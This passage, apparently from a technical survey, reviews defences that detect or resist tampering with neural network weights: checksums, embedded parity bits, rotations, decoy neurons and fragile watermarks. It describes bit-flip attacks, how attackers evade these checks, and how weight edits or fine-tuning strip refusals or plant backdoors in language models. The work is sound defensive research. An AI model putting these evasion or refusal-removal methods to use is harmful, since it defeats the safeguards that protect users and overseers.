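With masking, an attacker who doesn't know the key can't tell whether two changes will cancel. If the key adds one of the weights and subtracts the other, the changes reinforce each other instead, and S_A detects them. Changes can still cancel, but the attacker can't rely on it. Interleaving hides which weights share a group. In one of the paper's examples, a group contains every eighth weight, at positions 0, 8, 16 and so on. The spacing can differ between layers and be kept secret.

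The researchers tested an attacker who knows about the checksum but not the secrets, and who adds ten extra flips to the usual ten to try to cancel their effect on the checksum. On ResNet-20, detection fell sharply without interleaving but stayed close to its usual level with it.

Flips in lower bits can also go undetected. A flip in the second-highest bit changes M by 64, which changes the signature only about half the time. On ResNet-20, an attacker restricted to that bit needed about 30 flips to do as much damage as ten top-bit flips. A third signature bit, computed from ⌊M/64⌋, detects second-highest-bit flips but requires more storage.

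*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection, that one additional fault defeats the check if an attacker can also alter the stored signature. RADAR assumes that signatures are kept where Rowhammer cannot reach them and that the operating system's core is intact. The second assumption looks weaker after GPUThor, because someone with administrator control could replace the checking program itself.

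### Detection and recovery on ResNet-18

RADAR detected about 9.6 of the ten flips in ResNet-18 on average. When it flags a group, it can set every weight in it to zero. This loses the correct weights along with the corrupted one, but most weights are close to zero, so zeroing them usually does less harm than leaving one very large error. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, after ten flips and recovery. The unaltered model scored 69.79%, and the attacked model scored 0.18% before recovery.

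| Group size | Without interleaving | With interleaving |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 62.69% | 66.33% |
| 256 | 59.95% | 64.96% |
| 512 | 57.46% | 60.69% |

The paper's abstract gives a recovered accuracy above 69%, but the best measured result was 67.51%, after only five flips.

With groups of 512, the signatures take up 5.6 kilobytes. In a simulation of an Arm processor, the check added 0.58% to the running time without interleaving and 1.83% with it. The paper's figure of under 1% therefore applies only without interleaving. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard way of detecting errors in data, took about five times as long and needed 36.4 kilobytes.

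### What checking costs in a language model

Xu and colleagues argued in 2025 that inspecting weights for tampering does not scale, because "scanning billions of parameters is prohibitively expensive". They were writing about phones and other small devices, and they gave no measurements.

Liu and Chen have since implemented RADAR's checksum in software on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, and run four language models with groups of 512 weights. The table shows the change in running time.

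| Model | Processing the prompt | Generating one token |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | +2.2% | −1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +3.4% | +31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4.4% | +123.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo | +4.9% | +130.8% |

A *token* is a word or piece of a word. The GPU processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so one pass over the weights can handle thousands of them. When the model writes its answer, the GPU has to go through the weights again for every new token. Each of these passes involves much less computation, so the checksum makes up a large part of the work. For Mistral-Nemo, the checksum raised the time per token from about 55 to 128 milliseconds.

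The objection therefore holds for this way of checking, at least for long answers from larger models. Liu and Chen caution that their figures describe their own GPU version, and a more optimised one might do better. An operator could also check less often, but Li and colleagues point out that attackers can time their changes to avoid periodic checks.

Other designs add less overhead. *LM-Fix* (2025), a detection and recovery system for language models, reports catching up to 99% of single-bit flips while adding roughly 1% to 7.7% to the running time. NeuroPots checks only a few planted neurons.

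Storage also grows with the model. RADAR's signatures for Qwen2.5-7B take up about 3 megabytes, which is only 0.049% of the model's size but over 500 times what ResNet-18 needed. All the signatures must be stored in memory that an attacker cannot corrupt.

RADAR's recovery method transferred badly in tests by Liu and Chen. They ran 1,000 trials on each of four models, flipping about 0.03% of the weight bits at random in each trial and counting a perplexity above 100 as a failure. Without any defence, the models failed in 0.1% to 3.4% of trials. With RADAR, they failed every time, because the flips affected so many groups of weights that zeroing those groups ruined the model. The test was extreme, with millions of flips in the larger models, and provides little evidence about detection. It suggests that an operator who finds damage should reload a clean copy, which Li and colleagues also mention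 as an option.

### SANAI: check bits inside the weights

In *SANAI* (November 2026), Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues hide the check bits in the model, so the bits need no separate storage. Their method repairs errors as well as detecting them.

The method first finds the layers whose corruption does the most harm. For the language models, it groups the weights in these layers into sets of 12 and takes the top four bits of each weight, giving 48 bits per group. An error-correcting code turns these into 88 check bits, called *parity* bits. The method stores the parity bits in the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, where small changes barely affect the output. A secret key scrambles the parity bits and determines which weights are grouped together, so an attacker who targets neighbouring weights will usually hit several groups.

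The code can correct 12 errors in each group of 12 weights. Each weight has one sign bit, so an attacker who flips only sign bits can never cause more errors than the code can repair. Rahaman and colleagues confirmed this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where they flipped more than a million sign bits and recovered the exact original weights in the protected layers. They also repeated the SilentStriker attack on that model, which cut its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 70% to 37%. SANAI restored the score to 70%. In 20 trials on a smaller model, with 1 to 100 flips, SANAI detected and repaired every attack and raised no false alarms.

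These results depend on where the flips land. Most of the researchers' tests assume that faults strike only the protected layers, but they calculate that at most about 48% of a model can be protected, because the other layers have to store the parity. In one experiment, they protected 10% of ResNet-18 and flipped 500 bits. The code repaired every protected group, but accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 1.5% because of damage to the rest of the model.

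The choice of layers matters just as much. When the researchers ranked a language model's layers by the size of their weights, they missed the small attention matrices that the attacks target, and the model collapsed as if it had no defence. They found these matrices when they used gradients to rank the layers. Both rankings concern the model's general performance, and the experiments did not test whether SANAI protects refusals.

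SANAI addresses the objection about overhead with a small circuit that checks weights on their way into an AI accelerator, using a simpler code that detects any single bit flip. The circuit added 0.41% to the chip's area and caused no delays in tests with an image classifier small enough to fit on the chip. This makes a good case for building such checks into future chips, but it does not show how much overhead they would add on the GPUs that run language models today.

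The circuit raises a flag and leaves repairs to software. The flag is the tamper-evident part of SANAI, and an operator would want to record it, because silent repairs would hide both the attack and the damage.

Fine-tuning is a different kind of change because it usually moves many weights by small amounts. Rahaman and colleagues fine-tuned two image classifiers for ten epochs (passes through the training data). At two ordinary learning rates, every parity bit remained readable. This is useful for benign updates, but they did not test whether harmful fine-tuning would trigger the flag.

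### Rotated Robustness: hardening without detection

Liu and Chen propose a defence that does not check anything. They start from the observation that an error in a weight matters in proportion to the activation that the model multiplies it by:

Δy = x · Δw

Here Δw is the error in the weight, x is the activation and Δy is the resulting error in the output. A few activations in language models are far larger than the rest. In one layer of OPT-125M, for example, one position reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. In three models, the researchers traced a catastrophic single-bit failure to a weight connected to one of these outliers.

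Their method, Rotated Robustness, spreads the outliers out. If X stands for a layer's activations and W for its weights, the layer computes XW. The method inserts a rotation, Q, and its inverse, Qᵀ:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The two rotations cancel, so the result is the same apart from small rounding differences. But the model now stores the rotated weights, QᵀW, and multiplies them by the rotated activations, XQ. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, full mixing spreads a single outlier activation evenly across all of them, each receiving 1/64 of its original size. The effect of a flipped bit is then amplified much less. To save computation, the method mixes the largest activations most thoroughly and the others less.

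Liu and Chen attacked eight models with up to 100 bit flips, choosing each one to do the most damage. The undefended models passed a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With rotation, six of the eight never reached that level, and the other two lasted 79 and 99 flips. A standard rotation developed by other researchers for quantisation did about as well on the five models where neither rotation failed, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from rotation in general.

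The researchers also tried to reproduce the three catastrophic single-bit failures, assuming an attacker who knows every detail of the defence. Against RADAR, this took two coordinated changes that left the checksum unchanged. Rotated Robustness required between 1,906 and 12,197 changes, though an attacker who found a different weakness in the rotated model might need fewer.

Rotation increased prompt processing time by 5.2% to 14.1% and token generation time by 0.5% to 9.8%. For the larger models, it added much less overhead per token than RADAR's checksum.

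Rotation makes a model more tamper-resistant but not tamper-evident, because it gives no warning of an attack, whether or not the attack succeeds. The tests measured text prediction and general knowledge, so they don't show how well rotation would protect refusals.

### Data that a weight checksum misses

Rotated Robustness covers only the large weight matrices, not other stored numbers such as the *scale factors* that convert quantised weights back to their normal range. Corrupting one scale factor changes a whole group of converted weights but leaves the stored weights intact, so a checksum computed only on the stored weights would not detect it.

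A model's output also depends on data outside its weights. Programs that serve language models keep intermediate results in a *KV cache*, so that when several prompts begin with the same text, the GPU processes that text only once. A flipped bit in this cache can affect every later request that reuses the affected block. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block when it is complete and checking the hash before each reuse. If the hashes differ, the program discards the block and computes it again from the weights. This repairs the cache only if the weights are still correct, so an operator would need to check both the weights and the cache.

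## NeuroPots: decoy neurons that attract bit-flip attacks

RADAR's checksum covers every weight, and on larger language models it more than doubled the time needed to generate each token. Checking fewer weights would be faster, but the operator would need to know which ones an attacker will change. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) makes a few neurons in a classifier unusually easy to exploit, to attract bit-flip attacks, and then checks only the weights attached to those neurons. Security engineers call such a decoy a *honeypot*.

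A neuron is one unit of a layer, and it passes its activation to the next layer through its outgoing weights. Liu and colleagues call their decoys *honey neurons* and the decoys' outgoing weights *honey weights*. Honey neurons are the closest published design to a canary inside the weights, although a canary in the strict sense only reveals interference, and a honey neuron still does its ordinary work.

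### Why watching the weakest weights fails

Bit-flip attackers usually pick the weights with the largest gradients, but which weights those are depends on the data used to compute the gradients. Liu and colleagues attacked the ResNet-20 classifier three times with different batches of images. Twenty flips were enough to reduce its accuracy to chance, and no layer received a flip in all three attacks. A defense that always monitored the same few sensitive layers could easily have missed one of the attacks.

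Monitoring randomly chosen neurons did little better. To detect more than 90% of attacks on ResNet-20, the researchers had to monitor at least half of its neurons, which raised the time for one classification from 1.13 to 2.95 milliseconds. With decoys, they detected every attack by monitoring 2.8% of the neurons, and one classification took 1.24 milliseconds.

### How rescaling makes a neuron attractive

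The gradient for a weight is the activation that the weight carries, o, multiplied by an error term, δ, from the next layer:

∂L/∂w = o · δ

A larger activation therefore gives a larger gradient. The simpler of the two published methods, which needs no retraining, works like this:

1. Choose neurons at random in several layers, skipping any that always output zero.
2. Multiply each chosen neuron's activation by a factor γ, usually between 1 and 3.
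3. Divide its outgoing weights by γ, so that the next layer receives almost the same signal as before.
4. Store a clean copy of these honey weights, and their original sums, in protected memory.
5. While the model runs, add up the honey weights again. If a sum has changed, replace the affected weights from the clean copy.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 40, so it contributes 80 to the next layer. With γ = 2, the activation becomes 4 and the weight 20, and the contribution is still 80. Now an attacker flips the weight's top bit, which lowers it by 128. In the original neuron this shifts the contribution by 2 × 128 = 256. In the honey neuron it shifts it by 4 × 128 = 512. In general, if Δw is the change in the weight,

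(w/γ + Δw) · γo = (w + Δw) · o + (γ − 1) · Δw · o

The last term is the extra damage, and it is the bait.

A large γ makes honey neurons stronger bait but also makes them stand out, because they become the most active neurons in their layers. Liu and colleagues keep γ small so that the honey neurons are spread through the rankings, and they place at least two in each protected layer. The second method fine-tunes the model until the chosen neurons reach the larger activations.

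The check is a sum over each small group of weights. In an image classifier, a group is typically a 3-by-3 filter, and the processor can compute the sum with its ordinary arithmetic by feeding the layer an input of ones and zeros. Two flips within one filter would go undetected if their effects on the sum cancelled. RADAR uses masking to reduce the same weakness.

### Detection, repair and cost

Liu and colleagues tested five image classifiers and one speech classifier, all with 8-bit weights. They used three standard attacks, each run 50 times on each model, and four attacks adapted to the defence. The detection rate was 100% for every attack on every model.

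The table shows the overhead of the method without retraining. The last two columns give the average number of flips that DeepHammer, an attack designed around the limits of real Rowhammer, needed to reduce each model to guessing.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy with decoys | Extra time | Extra storage | Flips before | Flips with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 90.34% | 90.24% | 9.7% | 1.3% | 16 | 5 |
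| VGG-16 | 92.07% | 91.82% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 41 | 22 |
| AlexNet | 57.47% | 56.04% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 16 | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 72.56% | 71.05% | 5.1% | 0.5% | 11 | 8 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.89% | 69.96% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| WideResNet-28 | 97.73% | 97.12% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 6 | 3 |

Decoys are real vulnerabilities, and the flip counts show that a model containing them is usually easier to wreck. The overhead figures don't measure this drawback. If the check stops running, the operator is worse off than with the original model.

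Detection can be perfect even when the decoys catch only some of the flips, because it needs only one flip to land on a honey weight. In one attack on VGG-16, 10 of the 13 flips hit honey weights. The attack cut accuracy to 10.65%, and restoring the honey weights brought it back to 90.31% with the other three flips still in place. The attacker chooses each flip to build on the earlier ones, so undoing the first few removes most of the damage.

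Repair was less reliable than detection. Liu and colleagues counted a repair as successful if it brought accuracy within three points of the original. On average, repair succeeded after 85% to 90% of the standard attacks.

### When the attacker avoids the bait

The time saved depends on the attacker choosing the decoys. Liu and colleagues therefore tested attackers who understood the principle but didn't know which neurons were decoys, and who avoided weights or neurons that looked suspicious. The check still detected all of these attacks, but average repair success fell to between 75% and 82%. On three of the models, attackers who avoided a larger share of the sensitive weights needed more than 12 times as many flips.

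An attacker who knows exactly where the decoys are can avoid them, and the check then detects nothing. To counter this, the researchers turned all the neurons in the most sensitive layers into decoys and dampened other sensitive neurons, so that the attacker could only target weights that matter little. On ResNet-20, this raised the number of flips needed from 14 to as many as 243. This is tamper resistance rather than tamper evidence, because an attacker who manages all 243 flips still triggers no alarm. It may also protect less than it did in 2023, because GPUThor made flips far more plentiful on some GPUs, though an attacker still needs the right bits to flip.

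An earlier defence that used honeypots to detect *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, sets a discouraging precedent. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the detection rate of the defence's baseline version to 0%, and the defence's developers responded by adding randomness and further layers. NeuroPots had randomness from the start, but the adapted attacks it was tested against all still searched by gradient. Liu and colleagues list attacks that search in other ways as untested.

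### Crossfire adds hashes for the rest of the model

Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) object in *Crossfire* that NeuroPots cannot detect changes outside the honey neurons. It therefore cannot confirm that a repair is complete either. After restoring the honey neurons, an operator has to run the model on test data to find out whether it works, and even a good score would not prove that every weight has its original value. Kummer and colleagues also criticise selecting honey neurons at random because this sometimes picks unimportant or inactive ones, although Liu and colleagues exclude neurons that never activate.

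Their alternative, Crossfire, protects *graph neural networks*, which process data made of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. It first sets the smallest 75% of a model's weights to zero. Attackers often flip the top bits of weights close to zero, and if the original value was exactly zero, resetting the weight to zero repairs it perfectly. Crossfire then chooses honey neurons by their gradients, gives each its own scaling factor, and hashes every layer and the sum of every row and column in the layer's weight matrix.

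When a layer's hash changes, the row and column hashes locate the altered weights. Crossfire restores a honey weight from the protected copy. If another weight has moved outside the layer's original range, Crossfire clears its top bits until it fits, and it sets any remaining suspect weights to zero. Finally, it hashes the layer again. If the hash matches the original, the layer is back to its original state, and this check needs no test data. The layer hash is only four bytes long, which is long enough to catch accidental mismatches but far shorter than the hashes that protect signed files.

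The evaluation covered 2,160 experiments on six sets of molecules, with up to 55 bit flips. Crossfire, NeuroPots and RADAR all detected nearly every attack, so they differed mostly in repair. After 15 flips by an attack designed for graph networks, Crossfire restored the exact original weights in 41% of cases, compared with 5% for NeuroPots. Across all the experiments, it was 21.8% more likely than its competitors to restore the weights fully. The gap in prediction quality was sometimes much smaller. For up to 25 flips by a standard attack, Crossfire recovered 100% of the original quality and the best competitor recovered 98.6%.

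Once every layer has a hash, detection no longer depends on the attacker targeting the decoys, and the honey weights mainly help with repair. But hashing every layer requires reading every weight, which NeuroPots was designed to avoid. In Crossfire's small networks, hashing took about a tenth as long as running even a very simple layer. Kummer and colleagues did not test language models, where reading the weights is a much larger part of the work.

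### Fewer decoys in a flatter model

Another way to reduce the cost is to start with a model that has fewer weak points. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, train models so that their loss changes less sharply when the weights change. The *Hessian*, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace, Tr(H), adds up the curvature in every direction. The training adds a penalty for curvature to the ordinary loss, L:

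total loss = L + α · Tr(H)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the full Hessian would take far too long, so the researchers estimate the largest part of the curvature from random directions.

An ordinary ResNet-50 image classifier with 150 honey neurons withstood about 17 bit flips before losing more than 10% of its accuracy. The flatter version withstood about 16 with only 30 honey neurons. The number needed also fell from 25 to 10 in one smaller model and from 50 to 20 in another, a reduction of 60% to 80% across the three models. On ResNet-50, using fewer honey neurons cut the running time from 0.84 to 0.37 seconds and the extra storage from 99 to 34 kilobytes.

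"Protection" here means the number of flips a model survives. Pranto and colleagues did not report whether 30 decoys raise the alarm as often as 150, and a flatter model might give an attacker less reason to choose any particular neuron. Training also took up to ten times as long, although applying the penalty to only the last few layers reduced the increase to 18% for the larger models.

### Would decoys reveal an attack on refusals?

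Most of the attacks on NeuroPots tried to destroy accuracy, but an attacker who wants a language model to stop refusing would rather preserve its other abilities. Karamat and Chamon selected safety weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat much as Wei and colleagues had. Setting these weights to zero within one component of the MLPs changed 0.19% of the model. The model then failed to refuse 53% of harmful requests, while its score on a short test of general ability fell only from 52.2% to 51.6%. When they applied the method across the whole model and changed 2.95% of it, it failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests, but its general ability score fell to 47.1%.

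Decoys might still attract such an attacker. Enlarging an activation raises the gradient of any loss that the neuron affects, including one that measures refusals. One of the attacks that NeuroPots detected every time changed the model's answers for a single category and left the others intact, so the bait also works on attackers with narrower goals. But if a randomly chosen neuron has almost no influence on refusals, δ is close to zero and doubling the activation achieves little. The bait also has no effect on some ways of ranking weights. Karamat and Chamon multiplied each weight's size by the size of its activation, and the rescaling in NeuroPots leaves that product unchanged.

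Safety and ordinary ability may also overlap more than this selection suggests. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of neurons. Many of these neurons were also important for helpfulness, but the two behaviours needed different patterns of activation. An attack on refusals might therefore affect the same neurons as an attack on accuracy but change different weights.

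Decoy neurons matter only when an edit is small. Changing 0.19% of a 7B model alters about 13 million weights, and comparing 5,000 randomly chosen weights with the originals would miss the change less than once in 10,000 tries. Fine-tuning and abliteration usually change even more weights. Decoys would be most useful against attacks such as PrisonBreak, cited by Karamat and Chamon, which removed refusals with fewer than 25 bit flips. NeuroPots has no published results against PrisonBreak, and its experiments used classifiers, which don't refuse requests.

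### The search for canaries in safety-critical weights

Searches for "canary", "tripwire", "sentinel", "decoy" and "honeypot" up to December 2026 found no published system that plants alarm weights in or near the safety-critical weights of a language model. Several systems have similar names but work differently. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) plants nothing in the weights and instead compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. On a 0.5B model, this comparison perfectly separated clean versions from versions whose training data contained 1% harmful medical advice. *Tripwire* (2026) uses neurons linked to safety to trigger refusals in response to jailbreak prompts. *Let Them Steal* (2026) sets a honeypot for people who copy a model by querying it.

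One existing decoy does sit close to the refusal mechanism. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes decoy direction optimisation, a defence by other researchers that adds a false signal to a model's activations on harmful prompts. Someone attempting abliteration then finds and removes the false direction instead of the real refusal direction. The decoy is meant to keep refusals working and gives no warning. Attackers who adapted their search raised their success rate back to 0.65.

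The nearest result to a canary is a control experiment by Russinovich. He trained Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker on certain prompts, but only during a simulated abliteration. The marker appeared in 0.55% of responses before a real abliteration and 99.98% afterwards. When he trained the marker into the model in the ordinary way, it appeared in 78.31% of responses before and 0.14% after. The link between the marker and the loss of refusals therefore came from the simulated attack.

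Russinovich used the marker to test a training method meant to make an altered model give false answers to dangerous questions. He did not propose the marker as an alarm. Developers also receive no signal from weights they have released, so someone would have to question the altered copy and recognise the marker.

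## Fragile watermarks that break when weights change

A *watermark* is information that a developer hides in a model while leaving its behaviour almost unchanged. Most model watermarks exist to prove ownership, so their designers want them to survive changes to the model. A *fragile watermark* is designed to break if the weights change at all, so a verifier who finds it broken knows that somebody has changed the model. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) dates ownership watermarks for neural networks to 2017 and the first work on fragile ones to 2019. Researchers use the word "fingerprint" for both, so the papers are easy to confuse.

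### Why an ownership mark is no evidence of safety

An *ownership fingerprint* is a trait, either planted by a developer or acquired during training, that shows where a model came from. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) sets two requirements. A model derived from the original should still match it after modification, and an unrelated model should not match, even if it has the same architecture.

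Recent fingerprints for language models meet the first requirement well. In *FPEdit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted fingerprints by editing a small number of weights, and 94–100% of the fingerprints survived fine-tuning. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to give chosen answers to as many as 24,576 secret prompts with little loss of ability. These fingerprints also survived further training on ordinary instructions.

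That durability makes them useless as a safety check. If fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, as it did with Llama-2 in experiments by Wei and colleagues, the fingerprint will still be present.

A fingerprint taken from the refusal mechanism might be more informative. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) ran about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through each model. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, then averaged the resulting directions over the middle layers to get one vector per model. They compared these vectors by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

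In a test on 76 models derived from six base families, the method identified the right family every time. The table shows how similar different kinds of model were to the original.

| Model | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Quantised | 0.97–0.99 |
| With a LoRA adapter | 0.80–0.96 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merged with another model | 0.67–0.79 |
| Altered to break safety training | about 0.5 |
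| Unrelated | below 0.1 |

The models with broken safety training were still easy to trace to their family, so a correct match does not show that refusals are intact. Xu and Sheng suggest that the drop to 0.5 could serve as a sign of safety tampering. The idea is reasonable, but they tested only two such models, and the gap between these and ordinary derivatives is narrow. They say ordinary derivatives stay above 0.80, yet they report a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B at 0.68. A pruned Llama-3.1-8B scored only about 0.3 against other models in its family, although pruning is not an attack on safety training. They also did not test an attacker who deliberately preserves or erases the fingerprint.

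### A keyed mark spread through the weights

Most white-box designs for fragile watermarks borrow from older methods of hiding data in images. Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *DeepiSign-G*, hide a message in a model as follows:

1. Use a secret key to shuffle the weights into blocks of up to 2,048.
2. Apply the *Walsh–Hadamard transform* to each block. This replaces the weights with an equal number of coefficients, each of which adds some of the block's weights and subtracts the rest.
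3. Convert the coefficients to whole numbers.
4. Write the message into the lowest bits of about 1% of the coefficients, in places that the key determines. The message can record who made the model and how, and it ends with its own hash.
5. Reverse the transform and the shuffling to get a working model, with weights very slightly different from the originals.

A verifier with the key repeats the first three steps, reads the message and checks it against the hash at the end. The model contains this reference hash, so nobody has to store a separate copy.

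The transform makes the mark sensitive because every coefficient depends on every weight in its block. With just two weights, a and b, the coefficients are

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

If someone changes a by d, both coefficients change by d/√2. In a block of 2,048 weights, each coefficient changes by d/√2048, or about d/45. Such a block contains about 20 hidden bits, and a large enough change to any one weight disturbs them all. Each disturbed bit still has about an even chance of being correct, so the chance that all 20 are correct is about one in a million.

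The researchers tested the mark on image classifiers and one small text classifier. Some of their attacks planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A completely random retrieved message would have about 50% of its bits wrong.

| Change | Model | Hidden bits wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to 0.00001% of weights | ResNet-18 | 0.0099% |
| 512 weights set to zero | ResNet-18 | 4.34% |
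| One batch of backdoor training | Text classifier | 28.24% |
| One batch of training with swapped labels | ResNet-18 | 40.56% |
| One batch of backdoor training | Face recogniser | 48.90% |

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the smallest change altered roughly one of them. About ten of some 110,000 hidden bits came out wrong, which matches the calculation above. A single wrong bit makes the check fail. The face recogniser failed the check after one batch of malicious training, when the backdoor worked on only 1.5% of images containing the trigger.

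"Smallest" refers to the number of weights changed, not the size of the change. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, which is large compared with most weights in such a network. A tiny change to one weight could disappear when the method rounds the coefficients, and the experiments did not test how small a change the method can detect.

The mark had no measurable effect on accuracy. The face recogniser scored 77.84% with and without it, and the text classifier 84.47%.

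Abuadbba and colleagues prefer a hidden mark to a digital signature because people can lose signatures, and managing them takes extra infrastructure. This argument is not very persuasive, because the watermark's secret key needs safe storage too. A verifier who can read the weights can usually hash them, which is simpler and leaves the model unaltered. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that, to compete with cryptographic checks, white-box watermarks have to be faster or do something extra. Restoring the original weights and repairing damage are two such extras.

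### Reversible watermarks

Embedding a watermark changes the weights it is meant to verify. *Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication* (Guan, Feng et al., 2021) presents a watermark that the verifier can remove to recover the original weights exactly. The watermark contains a cryptographic hash of the whole original model.

The method first finds weights that matter little by feeding images through the network and selecting the parts of a layer whose outputs carry the least information. From each selected weight, it takes two neighbouring digits after the first significant one, adds a constant and treats the result as a whole number.

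Some of these numbers are more common than others. Suppose that 130 is the most common and 140 does not occur at all. The method adds 1 to every number from 131 to 139, which leaves no 131s. Each 130 can now store one bit, by staying at 130 for a 0 or moving to 131 for a 1. In general, if w is a number, b is the bit to hide, P is the most common value and Z is the unused one, the new number w′ is

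- w + b, if w = P
- w + 1, if w lies between P and Z
- w, otherwise.

To check a model, the verifier reads the bits, moves the numbers back, hashes the restored weights and compares the result with the hidden hash.

The researchers recovered the original weights of five image classifiers without error. The abstract reports an effect on accuracy of less than 0.5%, but one network's accuracy fell by 0.6 points, from 76.8% to 76.2%, when they marked three of its layers. The method detected every alteration they tried but, like any single hash, it cannot show which weights changed.

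### Self-embedding watermarks that locate and repair damage

A *self-embedding* watermark stores a partial backup of the weights inside the weights. In *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2023) worked with models that store each weight in 32 bits. The first 11 bits determine a weight's sign and approximate size, and the rest add precision that the model mostly doesn't need.

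The method therefore overwrites most of the later bits. The last nine become a checksum of the other 23, which shows whether that weight has changed. Other bits combine the weight's leading bits with those of its neighbour, in an order set by a secret key. If the checksum shows that one of the two weights is damaged, the verifier can rebuild its leading bits from the other. A random change to a weight has about a one in a million chance of passing both checks.

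Overwriting so many bits harms deep networks because small errors grow from layer to layer. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.93% to 58.27%. The researchers then adjusted one more bit in some of the weights, in whichever direction reduced the model's error, and accuracy rose to 74.01%. That last figure is probably slightly too high, because they used the test images to decide which adjustments to keep.

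In the repair tests, an attacker replaced randomly chosen weights in the first layer with random values. Repair worked well on the larger networks when the attacker altered less than about 20% of that layer.

Large language models usually store weights in 16 bits or fewer, so this layout would not fit. SANAI solves the space problem by storing its parity bits in less sensitive layers.

### Triggers whose labels encode a key

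Customers who see only a model's answers cannot read a mark in its weights. In *Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues built trigger images from a secret key and trained a classifier to give them preset labels, which customers can test. In a later comparison in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022) found that this extra training lowered accuracy by about 0.9 points.

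Yin and colleagues leave the classifier alone and train a second network, a generator, to produce suitable images. The secret key is a list of labels, one for each image. The generator starts from random noise and learns to minimise

L = L_cla + a · Var(P)

The first term is large when the classifier's labels differ from the key. Var(P) is the variance of the probabilities the classifier assigns to the possible labels, and a sets how much this variance counts. When the variance is low, several labels have similar probabilities, so a slight change to the classifier's weights is likely to change which label it outputs.

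In one example, the classifier gave the winning label a probability of 24.5% and five others about 15% each. Without the variance term, the classifier could label an image with 99.8% confidence, and a small change to the weights would rarely alter that label.

The developer sends the images and the key to the customer, who runs the images through the deployed model. If even one label differs from the key, the model has changed. The researchers used 100 images and fine-tuned ResNet classifiers for 60 epochs. When the parameter *a* was set to 100 or more, the share of matching labels fell sharply in the first epoch. The next table gives the average share over the whole run when only the last layer could change.

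| Value of a | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no change detected | no change detected |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 800 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Detection depends heavily on the value of the parameter *a*. With *a* = 1, the method failed to detect 60 epochs of fine-tuning. A classifier with 100 classes instead of 10 needed *a* = 4,000, and even then up to 97% of the labels matched at some point in the run.

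Detection within "the first epoch" is also slower than it sounds, because an epoch covers the whole training set, which in these experiments means tens of thousands of images. DeepiSign-G, by comparison, detected training on a single batch. The key in the experiments cycled through the labels in order, so anyone could have guessed it, and any secrecy would have to come from the images. Other researchers search directly for inputs whose outputs change when the weights change slightly, an approach that has since been applied to language models.

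### Semi-fragile marks and where they draw the line

A fragile watermark also breaks under benign changes. Quantisation, for example, would almost certainly destroy the message in DeepiSign-G. *Semi-fragile* watermarks are supposed to survive routine processing and break only under malicious edits, so their designers have to decide which changes are malicious.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, sort changes mainly by type. They count fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation as accidental, and built test inputs whose labels should stay the same after these changes but change after tampering. They report detecting up to 100% of malicious changes and tolerating accidental ones with an accuracy above 75%. If the second figure is the share of accidental changes that passed, up to a quarter could cause false alarms.

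*Semi-fragile neural network watermarking for content authentication and tampering localization* (2024) distinguishes malicious tampering from normal processing by whether the change severely damages the model's functions. Information hidden in the test inputs also shows where the damage is, with an average accuracy above 99.42%.

Neither way of separating harmless changes from harmful ones works well for refusals. Under the first, fine-tuning counts as harmless, although it can remove a language model's refusals. The second relies on damage to the model's functions, which an attacker who removes refusals tries to avoid. The researchers had backdoor attacks on image classifiers in mind, and these choices made sense for that case.

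Even for classifiers, the boundary depends on a setting. As Gao and colleagues explain in their survey, the inputs come from balancing two terms:

Loss = Loss₁ + α · Loss₂

Loss₁ moves an input towards the border between two labels, where small changes to the model affect how it labels the input. Loss₂ keeps the model's response to the input close to its response to a natural image, which makes the response more stable. According to the survey, the method's main weakness is that settings such as α are hard to choose for different situations. A developer would have to tune α on examples of changes to allow and changes to catch, and an attacker may use a kind of change that is not in those examples.

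### Forged marks

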